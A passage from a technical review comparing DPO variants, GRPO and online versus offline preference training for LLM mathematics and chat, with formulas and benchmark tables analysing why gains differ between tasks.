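Here |y_c| is the chosen solution's length in tokens and α sets the strength of the new supervised term. With α = 1 and a 100-token solution, the gradient of this term with respect to the solution's log-probability has magnitude 0.01. The corresponding gradient of the DPO loss with β = 0.1 starts at 0.05, so the supervised term is relatively weak at first. But the DPO gradient shrinks as the solutions separate. Once m reaches 2, it has fallen to 0.012, while the supervised gradient is still 0.01 and continues to raise the chosen solution's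 probability.

In the ablation, one round of training on GSM8K problems raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's score from 55.6% to 73.1% with the supervised term and to 61.8% without it. Both runs used pairs sampled before training, so fresh samples can't explain the 11-point difference. A supervised term doesn't always protect mathematics, since ORPO's didn't do so on Meng and colleagues' Instruct models.

DPO-Positive, from *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen solution has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

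$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(m - \beta\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

In the earlier example, changes of −2 and −10 in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions gave a lower loss than changes of +1 and 0. With λ = 5, the penalty raises the loss for the first outcome from 0.37 to 0.80. The second outcome now has the lower loss, which stays at 0.64 because the penalty doesn't apply when the chosen solution becomes more likely.

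Pal and colleagues found that a fall in the preferred response's likelihood was a particular risk when the two responses differed by only a few words. This fits the gradient calculation, since near-identical responses have similar gradients. A wrong solution made by changing one number in a correct one therefore isn't necessarily a safe training example, even if it locates the mistake precisely.

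### Contrasting steps instead of solutions

Another approach, Step-DPO (Lai et al., 2024), is designed to avoid lowering the probability of correct steps in wrong solutions. It finds the first wrong step in a solution, treats the problem and the correct steps before it as the prompt, and contrasts the wrong step with a correct one. The usual DPO loss then applies to two short continuations instead of two whole solutions.

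Step-DPO avoided the collapses in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but it changed scores on MATH and GSM8K by only −0.8 to +1.9 points, with an average of +0.7. It also depends on people or GPT-4 to find the first mistake.

Lu and colleagues create their step-level pairs automatically. They take a correct solution, cut it at a random step and have the same model continue from there, at a raised sampling temperature to make mistakes more likely. If the new continuation reaches a wrong answer, it is labelled as rejected and the original as chosen. The method assumes that the steps before the cut are correct. In a check of 87 solutions with correct final answers, only 2 of the 369 steps contained errors.

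They trained on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones. To check whether any gain came just from more data, they also ran plain DPO with about the same total number of pairs. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and then MATH.

| Starting model | Before | DPO, ordinary pairs | DPO, more ordinary pairs | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, finetuned by Lu and colleagues | 76.8 / 43.2 | 78.8 / 45.1 | 79.0 / 45.7 | 80.1 / 47.7 |
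| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 81.0 / 28.7 | 81.4 / 29.0 | 81.7 / 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1 / 39.3 | 79.2 / 42.9 | 78.3 / 41.1 | 80.4 / 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 86.4 / 55.8 | 87.0 / 57.6 | 88.2 / 57.5 | 88.5 / 58.1 |

Training on the step-controlled pairs gave higher scores than training on the same amount of ordinary data in all eight comparisons, by an average of about 1 point on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH, though several of these differences are smaller than the sampling error. On MathCoder-Mistral-7B, adding more ordinary pairs lowered both scores.

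Lu and colleagues say their loss applies only to the steps after the cut, but ordinary DPO on the full solutions would give the same loss for these pairs, because the terms for the shared opening cancel. The improvement must therefore come from the pairs, which share every step up to the cut, whereas independently sampled solutions seldom share their wording for long.

Full-Step-DPO still contrasts whole solutions but gives each step its own weight in the gradient. Xu and colleagues first train a process reward model, which scores individual steps. To train it, they label every step 1 if its solution reached the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. These labels are crude because a wrong solution can contain many good steps. But good steps also appear in correct solutions, so across many samples they should score higher than steps that mostly lead to wrong answers.

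If step i has score r_i, between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the chosen solution,} \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the rejected one}$$

Training therefore pushes the model most strongly towards the best steps of the chosen solution and away from the worst steps of the rejected one. This version raised all eight MATH and GSM8K scores, by 2.2 points on average, and seven of the eight scores on the two harder sets of problems.

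It isn't clear that the gains come from locating the mistakes. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so no step can have more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. Suppose a rejected solution has seven correct steps with scores of 1 and one wrong step with a score of 0. The wrong step gets 19% of the total weight, compared with 12.5% with equal weights, and the other 81% still lowers the probability of correct steps.

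A bigger change may be that the weights in each solution add up to 1. In plain DPO, every step has a weight of 1, so a solution with eight steps has a total weight of 8. When a long rejected solution outweighs a short chosen one, the chosen solution can easily become less likely, and Full-Step-DPO prevents this imbalance. Xu and colleagues treat the version with equal weights as equivalent to plain DPO, but this overlooks the division by the number of steps. They found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate value of γ, so the step scores seem to contribute something. Comparing plain DPO with a run whose equal weights add up to 1 would show how much of the improvement comes from the division alone.

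### A separate target for each step

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, drop the contrast between solutions. Their method, Direct Advantage Policy Optimization, first samples many completions from partial solutions and records how often they reach the correct answer. They then train a second model, the critic, to predict this success rate. Next, they sample several candidate next steps from each partial solution and use the critic to estimate each step's value. A candidate's advantage Â is its value minus the candidates' average value.

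With s for the problem and the steps so far, and a for the next step, the policy then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\hat{A}}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

This gives every step its own target. With IPO, which targets only the gap, both responses can still become less likely together.

Suppose two candidate steps would lead to the correct answer 70% and 30% of the time. Their advantages are +0.2 and −0.2, so with β = 0.1 the targets for their log-ratios are +2 and −2. Changes of −2 and −10 miss these targets by 4 and 8, for a total squared error of 80. Changes of +1 and 0 miss by 1 and 2, for a total of 5. The first pair of changes has the lower DPO loss but a much larger squared error.

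The policy can't always reach the targets. A log-ratio of +2 means making a step about seven times more likely, which is impossible if its probability is already 0.4. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the targets don't generally form a valid probability distribution, but prove that under certain conditions the method improves on the reference model unless that model is already optimal. The advantages are only as accurate as the critic, and training the critic requires many completions, which adds computation.

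They report gains in mathematics and code, including on a Qwen model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The basic method is offline, but repeating the whole process improved results further. Repeating it also adds fresh samples and more training, so the results of the repeated version don't isolate the effect of the new loss.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* has the same complication after its first round, because each later round samples new solutions from the latest model. GSM8K accuracy reached 81.6% after four rounds, but the 8.5 points gained after the first round can't be credited to the supervised term alone. Step-Controlled DPO and Full-Step-DPO sampled their training solutions only once, so their gains didn't depend on resampling.

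To separate the two effects, researchers could train with plain DPO and with a repaired loss, running each on fixed samples and on refreshed samples for the same number of updates. If refreshing the samples helps plain DPO much more than it helps the repaired loss, part of the benefit of online training in mathematics would come from avoiding a failure that a better offline loss can also prevent.

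## What the starting model can already produce

In recent work on mathematics, a model often learns from correct solutions it wrote itself. If it never writes a correct solution, no loss can make one more likely. The gains may therefore also differ because of what the starting model can already do. It may already be able to write in the style that judges of summaries and chat prefer, so training only has to make that style more frequent, but it may be unable to solve harder mathematics problems.

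### Pass@k and the room for improvement

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At k = 1 it equals ordinary accuracy, averaged over samples. If pass@256 is far above pass@1, the model can already solve many problems it usually gets wrong, and training could raise accuracy a lot just by making correct answers to them more frequent.

Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead draw n answers, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then average this quantity over the problems:

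$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. In the table, room for improvement is pass@256 minus pass@1 before training.

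| Test problems | Pass@1 before | Pass@256 before | Room | Pass@1 after | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 34.5 | 96.2 | 61.7 | 74.4 | 65% |
| Omni-MATH | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 | 25.1 | 25% |

The starting model could solve nearly every MATH500 problem within 256 attempts, so a small gain there wouldn't mean the problems were too hard for it. Omni-MATH had almost as much room for improvement, but training achieved much less of it. Among the Omni-MATH problems that the starting model solved at least once, it was right only about 15% of the time on average, compared with 36% on MATH500.

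When k is large, a model can also succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the starting model had solved 25 problems that it usually failed, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid working. On AIME, the same was true of 5 out of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case.

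For summaries and chat, the nearest equivalent is to let a reward model pick the best of k responses. By that measure, Ivison and colleagues' SFT model had plenty of room to improve at both chat and GSM8K.

### Problems that provide no training signal

Since GRPO needs both right and wrong answers in a group, its signal depends on how often the model solves the problem. If it does so with probability p, a group of eight samples is mixed in this way with probability

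$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

*CoScale-RL* (2026) multiplies the same expression by the group size to get the average number of samples that contribute a gradient. At p = 0.01 and a group size of eight, the average is about 0.6.

| Success rate p | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 64 | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | ~100% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 92% |
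| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |

A problem can therefore count as solvable under pass@256 and still provide almost no training signal. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a problem with a success probability of p = 0.05 per attempt, where 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. Eight attempts would still all fail about two thirds of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs have to skip a problem when every attempt fails.

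In chat, eight responses to the same prompt almost never get identical scores, because a reward model outputs a real number. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns even tiny differences into advantages of normal size. The policy therefore almost always gets a training signal, but if the eight responses are equally good, it learns from the reward model's noise.

A finer-grained reward can restore a signal in mathematics too. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) reward a chain of reasoning by how likely it makes the reference answer. If the reward is the probability itself, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand barely changes the reward. With the logarithm of the probability, the same rise counts as much as one from 1% to 100%. On mathematics with checkable answers, the logarithmic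 reward did about as well as right-or-wrong rewards, or better. On long answers, it only matched supervised finetuning.

*DiPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder method to encourage exploration. In some groups where every answer is wrong, it gives a reward of 1 to the answer that was least predictable to the model. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.6 points compared with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

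Developers can check for this problem before training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) samples up to 256 answers to every training problem and sorts the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer takes. It calls problems that need 33 to 256 attempts "Frontier" and those still unsolved after 256 "Beyond". If most of the training set falls into these two groups, ordinary GRPO with eight samples will waste most of its computation.

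### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, rather than teaching it to solve new ones. They compared models before and after training against verifiers, using several sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Llama model on six mathematics benchmarks, along with tests of code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. When models had tens or hundreds of attempts and needed only one to be correct, the starting models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

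On AIME 2024, the trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the starting model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model finetuned on a stronger model's reasoning stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts per problem.

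The narrowing grew with longer training. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 was 69.1% before training, 68.3% after 150 steps and 63.9% after 450, while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%. Some of the loss may come from repetition, because each step used 128 prompts from a set of only 2,000, so 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same problems. After 150 steps with each of six algorithms, pass@256 was within about 2 points of its starting value on Omni-MATH and slightly above it on MATH500.

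ProRL, a 2025 project, is the best-known reply. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for much longer and on more varied tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. They reported that it solved problems the starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this claim using thousands of attempts per question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

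| Questions | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 |
| Other reasoning tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 |

These figures are for the second version of the ProRL model. Some of the turnover must be luck, since a model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts may well miss it next time. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

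Long training made some new problems solvable, mostly outside mathematics, but a larger number became unsolvable within the same number of attempts. For most users, more reliable answers matter more than these changes. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, though both solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts.

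The number of samples per prompt may limit these long runs. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps. With 16 samples per prompt, the model's performance stagnated and then declined, but with 512 it improved again. One possible reason is that a larger sample is more likely to produce a mixed group. At p = 0.01, the mixed-group formula gives a 15% chance with 16 samples and over 99% with 512.

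### Results from 2026

In several newer experiments, mostly outside mathematics, the trained model kept its lead even when both models had many attempts at each problem (large k). *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27B model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained on competitive programming also kept a substantial lead at pass@256. Both experiments started from a model that had already had supervised finetuning, so they don't show that the new solutions were beyond the original pretrained model.

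Fewer attempts give weaker evidence about what the starting model can produce. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. *PRISM* (2026) found that the pass rate on code prompts the starting model had failed all 16 times rose steadily during training. But a model with a true success rate of 17% would fail 16 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the starting model may already have been able to solve many of those prompts.

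In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed much of this doubt by pretraining a model from scratch on chains of symbol rewrites, such as replacing "dff" with "b", so that they knew everything it had learned. They then trained it with GRPO to reduce a long string to a single symbol, rewarding only the final answer. On the harder problems, applying the known rules one by one takes more tokens than the model may write, so it needs shortcuts that combine several rules.

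The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, and an audit of its rewrites showed that it increasingly used valid shortcuts.

This is consistent with the mixed-group formula. A problem with no successes provides no signal of its own, but the formula applies to one problem at a time, and all problems share the model's parameters. In this experiment, 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve with the known rules, and the two hardest groups appeared only in the test. The model could then solve harder problems using shortcuts it had discovered on easier ones.

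Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with finetuning on the model's own correct solutions. The finetuned model improved faster at first but then levelled off. It tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Finetuning teaches the model to reproduce every step of a correct solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO makes steps less likely if they are more common in failed solutions. The shortcuts also depended on how the pretraining data had organised the basic rules. They found similar results when they tested a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on circuit simplification.

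*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had earlier shown another way to train a model that starts with a zero success rate, using programming puzzles. The model first earned partial credit for each test its program passed. Its progress soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions, but when the reward switched to complete solutions, it eventually solved nearly all the puzzles. Final-answer grading in mathematics offers no partial credit.

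For mathematics, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Their method raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit and finetuned the model on a stronger model's solutions before continuing with GRPO. Because the solutions came from outside the model, this supports the view that coverage limits ordinary training in mathematics, but it also suggests that a few well-chosen examples can extend that coverage.

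### How much of chat is style

The other half of the explanation is that chat training only changes style. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a version of this in *LIMA*. Under their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. They got a capable assistant by finetuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

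In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took answers from finetuned chat models and checked, token by token, what the underlying pretrained model would have written next. At most positions both models favoured the same token. They differed mainly on stylistic words, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. The researchers also got good chat answers from pretrained models without any finetuning, using a prompt with a system message and as few as three examples.

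Later tests weaken the case that prompting is enough. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that models given this prompt still did worse than finetuned models on standard chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that a handful of examples was enough to teach a model the style of a mathematics answer, but its accuracy kept rising with more examples.

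Counting changed tokens also understates what training does. At each position, the pretrained model is given the finetuned model's answer so far, so a few early choices can determine much of what follows. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries also covered important information better, which is hard to call a difference in style.

The token evidence doesn't distinguish chat from mathematics very well either. Yue and colleagues found that a pretrained model also gives high probabilities to the mathematical solutions written by the same model after reinforcement learning. The two tasks differ more clearly in how often a few samples contain a useful contrast. Two chat responses nearly always differ in something a judge cares about, whereas eight attempts at an olympiad problem may all be wrong.

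### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to be accurate. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

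*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Qwen models had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any problem in LiveMathBench, which came out later. Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model.

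*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise suggests that random rewards push the model towards retrieving memorised answers instead of reasoning. But memorised test answers don't explain why an uninformative reward would have a consistent effect. Without clipping, random rewards should push the policy in no particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours habits the model already has, which in Qwen's case means reasoning in code.

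*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that clipping matters but argues that it mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that its training data wasn't contaminated, but this doesn't answer the evidence from MATH500 because that evidence concerns test problems. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, since gains from random rewards have also appeared on models outside the Qwen family.

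*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later in midtraining, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so something about the model must matter besides the quality of the responses it samples.

A run with random rewards is a useful control for explaining a gain in mathematics. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards reproduced about three quarters of the MATH500 gain. That part of the gain is therefore not evidence that a verifier taught the model better mathematics.

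### How earlier training changes the measured gain

Pretraining on mathematics can make the gain from finetuning smaller on one benchmark and larger on another. Li, Yang and colleagues trained three pretrained Qwen models with GRPO on the same problems.

| Starting model | MATH500 | Gain | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 → 79.2 | 37.6 | 7.1 → 20.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.5 → 85.8 | 37.4 | 9.6 → 26.7 | 17.1 |
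| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.8 → 89.1 | 22.3 | 8.3 → 31.7 | 23.3 |

Qwen3-8B gained the least on MATH500, where it already did well, and the most on AIME, where all three models started below 10%. A higher success rate on moderately hard problems means more training groups with both correct and incorrect answers, which may have helped Qwen3-8B with the harder problems. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences there are uncertain.

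The gain also depends on how researchers measure the starting score. Yue and colleagues put Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5% on MATH500 before training, 7 points lower than Li, Yang and colleagues did. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that putting problems in the official chat format considerably lowered pretrained Qwen models' scores, because those models had never been trained on that format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the format. The instruction-finetuned version gained little from the same training.

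Earlier finetuning can therefore produce gains that would otherwise be attributed to reinforcement learning, but it can also make new gains possible. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset with either supervised finetuning or DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model was more accurate with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the supervised model solved more problems when given 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). A developer who plans further reinforcement learning might do better to start from the supervised model, even though its single-attempt accuracy is lower.

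## The same model trained offline and online on different tasks

The most direct test of the offline explanation is to train one model both offline and online, on both mathematics and chat. If mathematics gains less because training is offline, switching to online training should help mathematics more than chat and shrink the difference between their gains. Lanchantin and colleagues ran this experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the difference grew.

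### One starting model, two tasks

The mathematics training used about 260,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection with reference answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a verifier checked them, and a random correct solution and a random wrong one formed the preference pair. The chat training used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the model's responses to each message, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair.

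The table shows the scores, where s is again the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates the responses. The NuminaMath column uses held-out problems from the training collection, and AMC23 is a small set of competition problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
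| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all five scores. GRPO has a very different loss, but it scored within a point of online DPO on all three mathematics tests. On chat, GRPO did worse on AlpacaEval 2 and better on Arena-Hard. The switch from offline to online training seems to matter much more than the choice between these two losses once training is online.

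### How much of the online gain offline training captures

A simple way to compare the tasks is to ask what share of the online gain each one already gets from offline training:

$$\text{offline share} = \frac{\text{offline score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{online score} - \text{starting score}}$$

On Math500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points and online DPO gained 11.3, so the offline gain was 56% of the online gain. On AlpacaEval 2 with the GPT-4-1106 judge, the gains were 25.9 and 55.8 points, a share of 46%. The offline explanation predicts a lower share for mathematics, but here it is higher. Each share compares gains within a single benchmark, but assumes that a point is worth roughly the same at different score levels.

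The next table adds the other benchmarks. Its last two columns divide each chat gain by the Math500 gain, with both in log-odds.

| Score | Start → offline → online | Offline share | Chat gain ÷ Math500 gain, offline | Chat gain ÷ Math500 gain, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 → 53.7 → 58.7 | 56% | – | – |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 → 36.4 → 39.6 | 44% | – | – |
| AMC23 | 23.7 → 28.8 → 32.9 | 55% | – | – |
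| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | 27.3 → 53.2 → 83.1 | 46% | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o (probable) | 32.0 → 39.4 → 62.8 | 24% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 (probable) | 21.3 → 38.3 → 60.1 | 44% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 27.8 → 38.2 → 50.4 | 46% | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The labels on the two rows marked "probable" may be swapped, because the published results conflict. In the main chat table, the scores under AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o are 21.3, 38.3 and 60.1. But a later table lists 32.0 and 62.8 as the starting and online scores for that benchmark and judge, and the error estimates beside those numbers have the form that the caption describes for AlpacaEval. This suggests that two columns were swapped. However, Lanchantin and colleagues report that online DPO improved on offline DPO's AlpacaEval win rate by 56.6%, averaged over the judges, which matches the headings as printed.

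The conflict affects how much the results change when GPT-4o is the judge. According to GPT-4o, the chat gain from offline training was only 24% of the gain from online training under the probable reading, and 44% under the other. Under either reading, offline training achieved a smaller share of the online gain on all four chat measures than on Math500.

The result is less clear with NuminaMath, whose offline share of 44% is about the same as for most of the chat scores. When NuminaMath replaces Math500 in the comparison, the ratio for AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4-1106 barely changes, from 10.1 offline to 10.5 online, and the ratios for two of the other chat scores fall slightly. Small errors also matter, since an offline Math500 score 1.5 points lower would reduce the Math500 share from 56% to 42%. The evidence therefore doesn't show that offline training limits chat more than mathematics in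 proportion to what each can gain. It is more consistent with online training roughly doubling both gains.

Doubling both gains increases the difference between them. The chat gain on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4-1106 exceeded the Math500 gain by 0.86 log-odds offline and 2.12 online. Online training raised the Math500 score to 58.7%, but would have had to raise it to about 73% to match even the offline chat gain.

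Comparing the 8B model with a larger one gives another measure of the gains on each task. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 67.2% on Math500 and, with the GPT-4o judge, 56.4 on Arena-Hard. Offline training closed 32% of the gap between the two models on Math500 and 36% on Arena-Hard, so the offline gains were nearly equal on this measure. Online training closed 57% and 79% respectively. On AlpacaEval 2, the 8B model reached 62.8, well above the 70B model's 43.5. This measure depends on how much better the 70B model is at each task, but it again gives no sign that online training brings the gains in mathematics closer to those on the other tasks.

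### What else differed between the tasks

The mathematics and chat runs used different prompts, graders, scores and training settings. Most of these stay the same between the offline and online runs on each task, so they don't undermine the finding that online training helps on both. But they make it harder to know why the benefit was larger on one task than on the other.

The number of prompts may be especially important. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or 48 passes over the same 1,000 messages. The policy wrote new responses on each pass of the online run, while the offline run kept training on responses from the starting model. A single pass over the mathematics problems would take about 4,000 steps, so even the offline mathematics run had a large supply of new problems. Fresh responses could therefore have helped chat partly by compensating for the lack of new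 prompts. An offline chat run on 50,000 different messages would test this.

The KL penalty was also ten times weaker on chat (β was 0.01 instead of 0.1), which may explain some of the larger chat gain.

The tasks also differed in how the reference model in the DPO loss was handled. On mathematics, it moved with the policy in the online and semi-online runs but stayed fixed in the offline run. On chat, it stayed fixed in all runs. A moving reference allows the policy to drift further from the starting model, which could have increased the benefit of switching to online training on mathematics. Mathematics still gained fewer points from the switch than chat did.

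The larger chat gains might also be partly an artefact of the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses grew longer during online chat training because the reward model favoured longer ones and the policy exploited this. They chose the final checkpoint by its length-adjusted reward on about 470 held-out prompts, and AlpacaEval's score also adjusts for length, but both adjustments are imperfect. The mathematics verifier doesn't reward length.

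The error estimates come from sampling 50 answers per problem, so they don't include variation between repeated training runs. All the runs started from the same model, which its developers had already finetuned extensively. A model with more unused ability in mathematics might gain more from either offline or online training.

Online training may improve mathematics mainly by stopping correct solutions from becoming less likely. If so, adding an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen solution should do little once training is online. Lanchantin and colleagues added this loss to their online and semi-online mathematics runs and saw no benefit. The chosen solutions' log-probabilities hadn't fallen much without it. They didn't add the loss to the offline run, so it remains unknown whether it would recover some of the 5 points by which offline DPO trailed online DPO on Math500.

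### PPO and DPO on the same preference pairs

Ivison and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets. PPO scored higher than DPO by 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.9 on coding, but by only 0.1 on instruction following, a pattern that seems to support the offline explanation.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's.

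| Preference pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (answers from a website) | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | +1.0 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −1.0 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| **Average** | **+1.3** | **+2.9** | **+0.1** | **−2.5** |

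DPO, the offline method, added an average of 0.7 points to the SFT model's reasoning score, about a third of the 2.0 points that PPO added online. On instruction following, DPO added 4.9 points, or 98% of PPO's 5.0-point gain. The difference between these shares is in the direction that the offline explanation predicts.

Even so, most of the gap between the tasks remained. The gain in instruction following was larger than the gain in reasoning by 4.2 points with DPO and 3.0 points with PPO, so moving to PPO removed a little over a quarter of the difference. All of that reduction came from Nectar, where DPO had lowered the reasoning score from 47.8 to 45.8 and PPO raised it to 51.2. Without Nectar, the difference was 3.7 points with DPO and 3.8 with PPO.

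PPO's larger lead on coding also comes mostly from DPO making the model worse. Averaged over the five datasets, DPO lowered the SFT model's coding score by 1.6 points and PPO raised it by 1.3.

The small lead on instruction following is also misleading, because that category averages both versions of AlpacaEval with the program-scored IFEval. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO did better on both versions of AlpacaEval, with an average lead of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. For the category average to rise by only 0.1, PPO must have trailed DPO on IFEval by about 3 points. Online training gained more on judge-scored open-ended chat than on reasoning, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment.

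The pattern is similar for Llama 3. PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.8 points higher than DPO on reasoning and 5.6 points higher on instruction following. This comparison comes from a single pair of runs that used the older model's settings.

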